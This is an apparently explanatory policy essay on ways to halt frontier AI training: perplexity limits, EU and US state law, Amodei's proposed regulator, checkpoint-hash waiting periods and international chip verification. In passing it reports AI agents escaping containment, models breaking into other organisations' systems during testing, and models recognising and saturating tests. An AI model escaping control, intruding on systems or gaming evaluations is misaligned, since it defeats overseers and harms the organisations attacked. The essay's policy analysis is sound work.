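Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 per cent. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.92. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 2.5. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equal to that of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

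OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Models | Abilities OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
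| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | Sharp gains in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A recent model | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might first need a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. He sees this as urgent because he thinks AI could help discover fundamentally better training methods as soon as 2027.

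A developer can measure perplexity during pre-training, so it could stop at a perplexity limit before the riskier reinforcement learning stage. Unlike a limit on computing power, this limit also accounts for better training methods.

But the measure misses most of what happens after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity (Mint's *Explained*). Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress in between. A company could also stop pre-training just short of the limit and use the rest of its computing power for RL.

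Perplexity per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of each model's token probabilities add up to 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens averages 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 130 averages 0.69 and seems to have reached the level that worries Pachocki.

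Dividing by the passage's length in bytes would solve this problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this when he published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. Microsoft could compare that score directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Other companies would need a shared test that none of them had trained on.

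The best possible score is also unknown, though it must be above zero because no model can predict every token perfectly. Suppose the lowest achievable log-perplexity were 0.60. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from 0.99 to 0.91, would have closed about a fifth of the gap. A step from 0.70 to 0.68 would also close a fifth, with only a quarter of the change in score. Limits would therefore have to get closer together as models improve, and small measurement errors would matter more. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured.

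Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He also did not say who would check that a company had met the safety condition (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*). Perplexity therefore seems more useful as a warning than as the only limit. A developer could stop and test a model thoroughly when it reached an agreed score, and a separate limit could cover what the model gains in reinforcement learning.

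Even sharing the scores may be legally difficult. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its scores, but notes that securities law restricts what the company can safely say until 14 December because it has just sold shares to the public.

### What the law requires before release

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to halt. A company that signs it promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again before going on. But the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. Meta declined to sign, though companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act.

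Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require safeguards for a model that raises serious concerns, restrict its sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, such a fine could outweigh the gain from continuing. But these powers are aimed at models on the European market, and it is doubtful that they cover a model that a company in California uses only internally.

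California's SB 53, which also protects staff who report dangers, does cover internal use. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including models that evade oversight. They must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas it would take $1 billion to change the companies' decisions in the invented example above.

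New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups both laws with Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, but developers decide for themselves whether to stop.

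The federal government may have gone further for some models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes a framework that followed an executive order in June. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

The EU, Californian and New York rules give no official explicit power to stop a training run or take a model away from a company's own staff. The FDA and FAA have much more control because companies need their clearance before the first human dose or the first test flight. In an emergency, the FAA can also ground a prototype immediately by suspending its experimental certificate.

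The FAA also controls when rocket companies may fly again. After the first Starship flight failed in April 2023, SpaceX had to complete an investigation that identified 63 corrective actions. Starship didn't fly again until November. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to resume training after its agents escaped for the second time, and it did so in 11 days.

### Amodei's proposed law

In June 2026 Amodei called for a regulator modelled on the FAA, with power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. By November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well. Mynavi News describes five parts of the law he now proposes for companies at or near the frontier:

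- Developers assess risks before they start training a new frontier model and before their staff begin using it. They also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a third party it approves, tests models and audits developers. If the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
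- Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Models above set levels of capability must meet matching safety and security standards. If they don't, the authorities can block training or deployment.

The power to block training would fill the largest gap in current law. It would also change the companies' incentives, because a regulator could stop every American developer whose model had the same problem. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules.

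The waiting period would limit how often developers could use a new model to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, they could do this at most about four times a year, even if training took no time. With a 60-day wait, the maximum would be about six. But the wait wouldn't limit how much models improve each time. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would keep progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

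A waiting period also needs a start date that outsiders can verify. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests the developer send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code calculated from its exact weights. Any change to the weights changes the code, so the auditor can check, without holding a copy of the model, whether staff are using the registered version. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety tests until the wait ended. Lawmakers might start with a wait of 10 days and work up to 90.

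annawang's rule is broader than Amodei's because it delays nearly all internal use, not just research on more capable models, which avoids arguments about what counts as safety research. Training could continue during the delay, since blocking it would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already loose. She also mentions a much stricter proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

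Of the five parts, companies have made the most progress on embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry. But evaluators still see less than employees do, according to Mowshowitz, and they can't stop anything. He also worries that audits will achieve little unless somebody decides what happens when a company fails one.

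Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has since said that getting his proposals passed will be one of his top priorities. Bullock says an easy test would be to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

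### The case against an imposed halt

Many opponents worry that a halt in the United States would help China. President Trump has used this argument to call for lighter rules. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

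The proposed waiting period would use up some of that lead. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a developer that waited 90 days would lose about 45 days of progress, between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. It could lose as much again with each new model. Amodei would try to preserve the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and securing model weights better. Securing the weights would be worthwhile in any case, because the United States gains little from racing ahead if China can steal the result.

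Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei wouldn't, China isn't his main objection.

A halt might also delay protection against other people's AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He says defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument supports letting defenders use a model that is already well contained. It is a much weaker reason to start a training run that the developer can't contain, because the new model might itself become the threat.

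Regulators can also be wrong. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining how to control them. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep smaller competitors out. Too much closeness between a regulator and a company is dangerous, as when Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on the ten-second test result. In his June proposal, Amodei limited the government to four areas of risk and called for protection against political favouritism. The FDA's duty to explain a hold in writing and the sponsor's right to appeal would also be worth copying.

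Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have almost the opposite concern. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do, so a regulator that judges models one at a time will approve dangerous ones. Companies would then continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This argument is hard to dismiss because models can recognise tests and saturate them. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to prove that a run is safe enough and refusing permission when the evidence is poor, as the FDA can. If the evidence is always poor, this amounts to a general halt.

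### What an international halt would need

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive rules. But an American law can't stop a Chinese company from developing such AI. If superintelligent AI could be catastrophic no matter who builds it, preventing it requires an agreement that covers every country able to build it, and a way to detect cheating.

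Inspectors would start with the chips. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which the EU's extra duties begin, would take about 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The chips would use roughly 5 megawatts of electricity, a tiny fraction of what the largest AI data centres use, so inspectors couldn't rely on satellite pictures to find them. Governments would need a register of where advanced chips are, and inspections to check it.

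New chips are easier to control than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, and the most advanced chip factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A few governments could therefore limit or track the supply of new chips, but chips sold before the agreement would remain in use for years.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Pre-training on many chips requires exchanging large amounts of data between them very quickly, so limiting the connections between chips would make pre-training much harder. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the chips spend much of their time running the model on tasks, which looks like ordinary customer use. An agreement that let people keep using existing models would need software records that inspectors could trust, or regular checks in which inspectors reran part of the computation.

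The limit would have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could do with 400 chips what had taken 3,200. Countries would then have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips, or restrict research on training methods as well. They would also have to protect the weights of existing models from theft.

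Governments are a long way from such an agreement. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help them deal with an escaped model but wouldn't limit what either country trains. A national power to halt development would still be useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, are all American companies, so a US regulator could have stopped those tests without an agreement with China.
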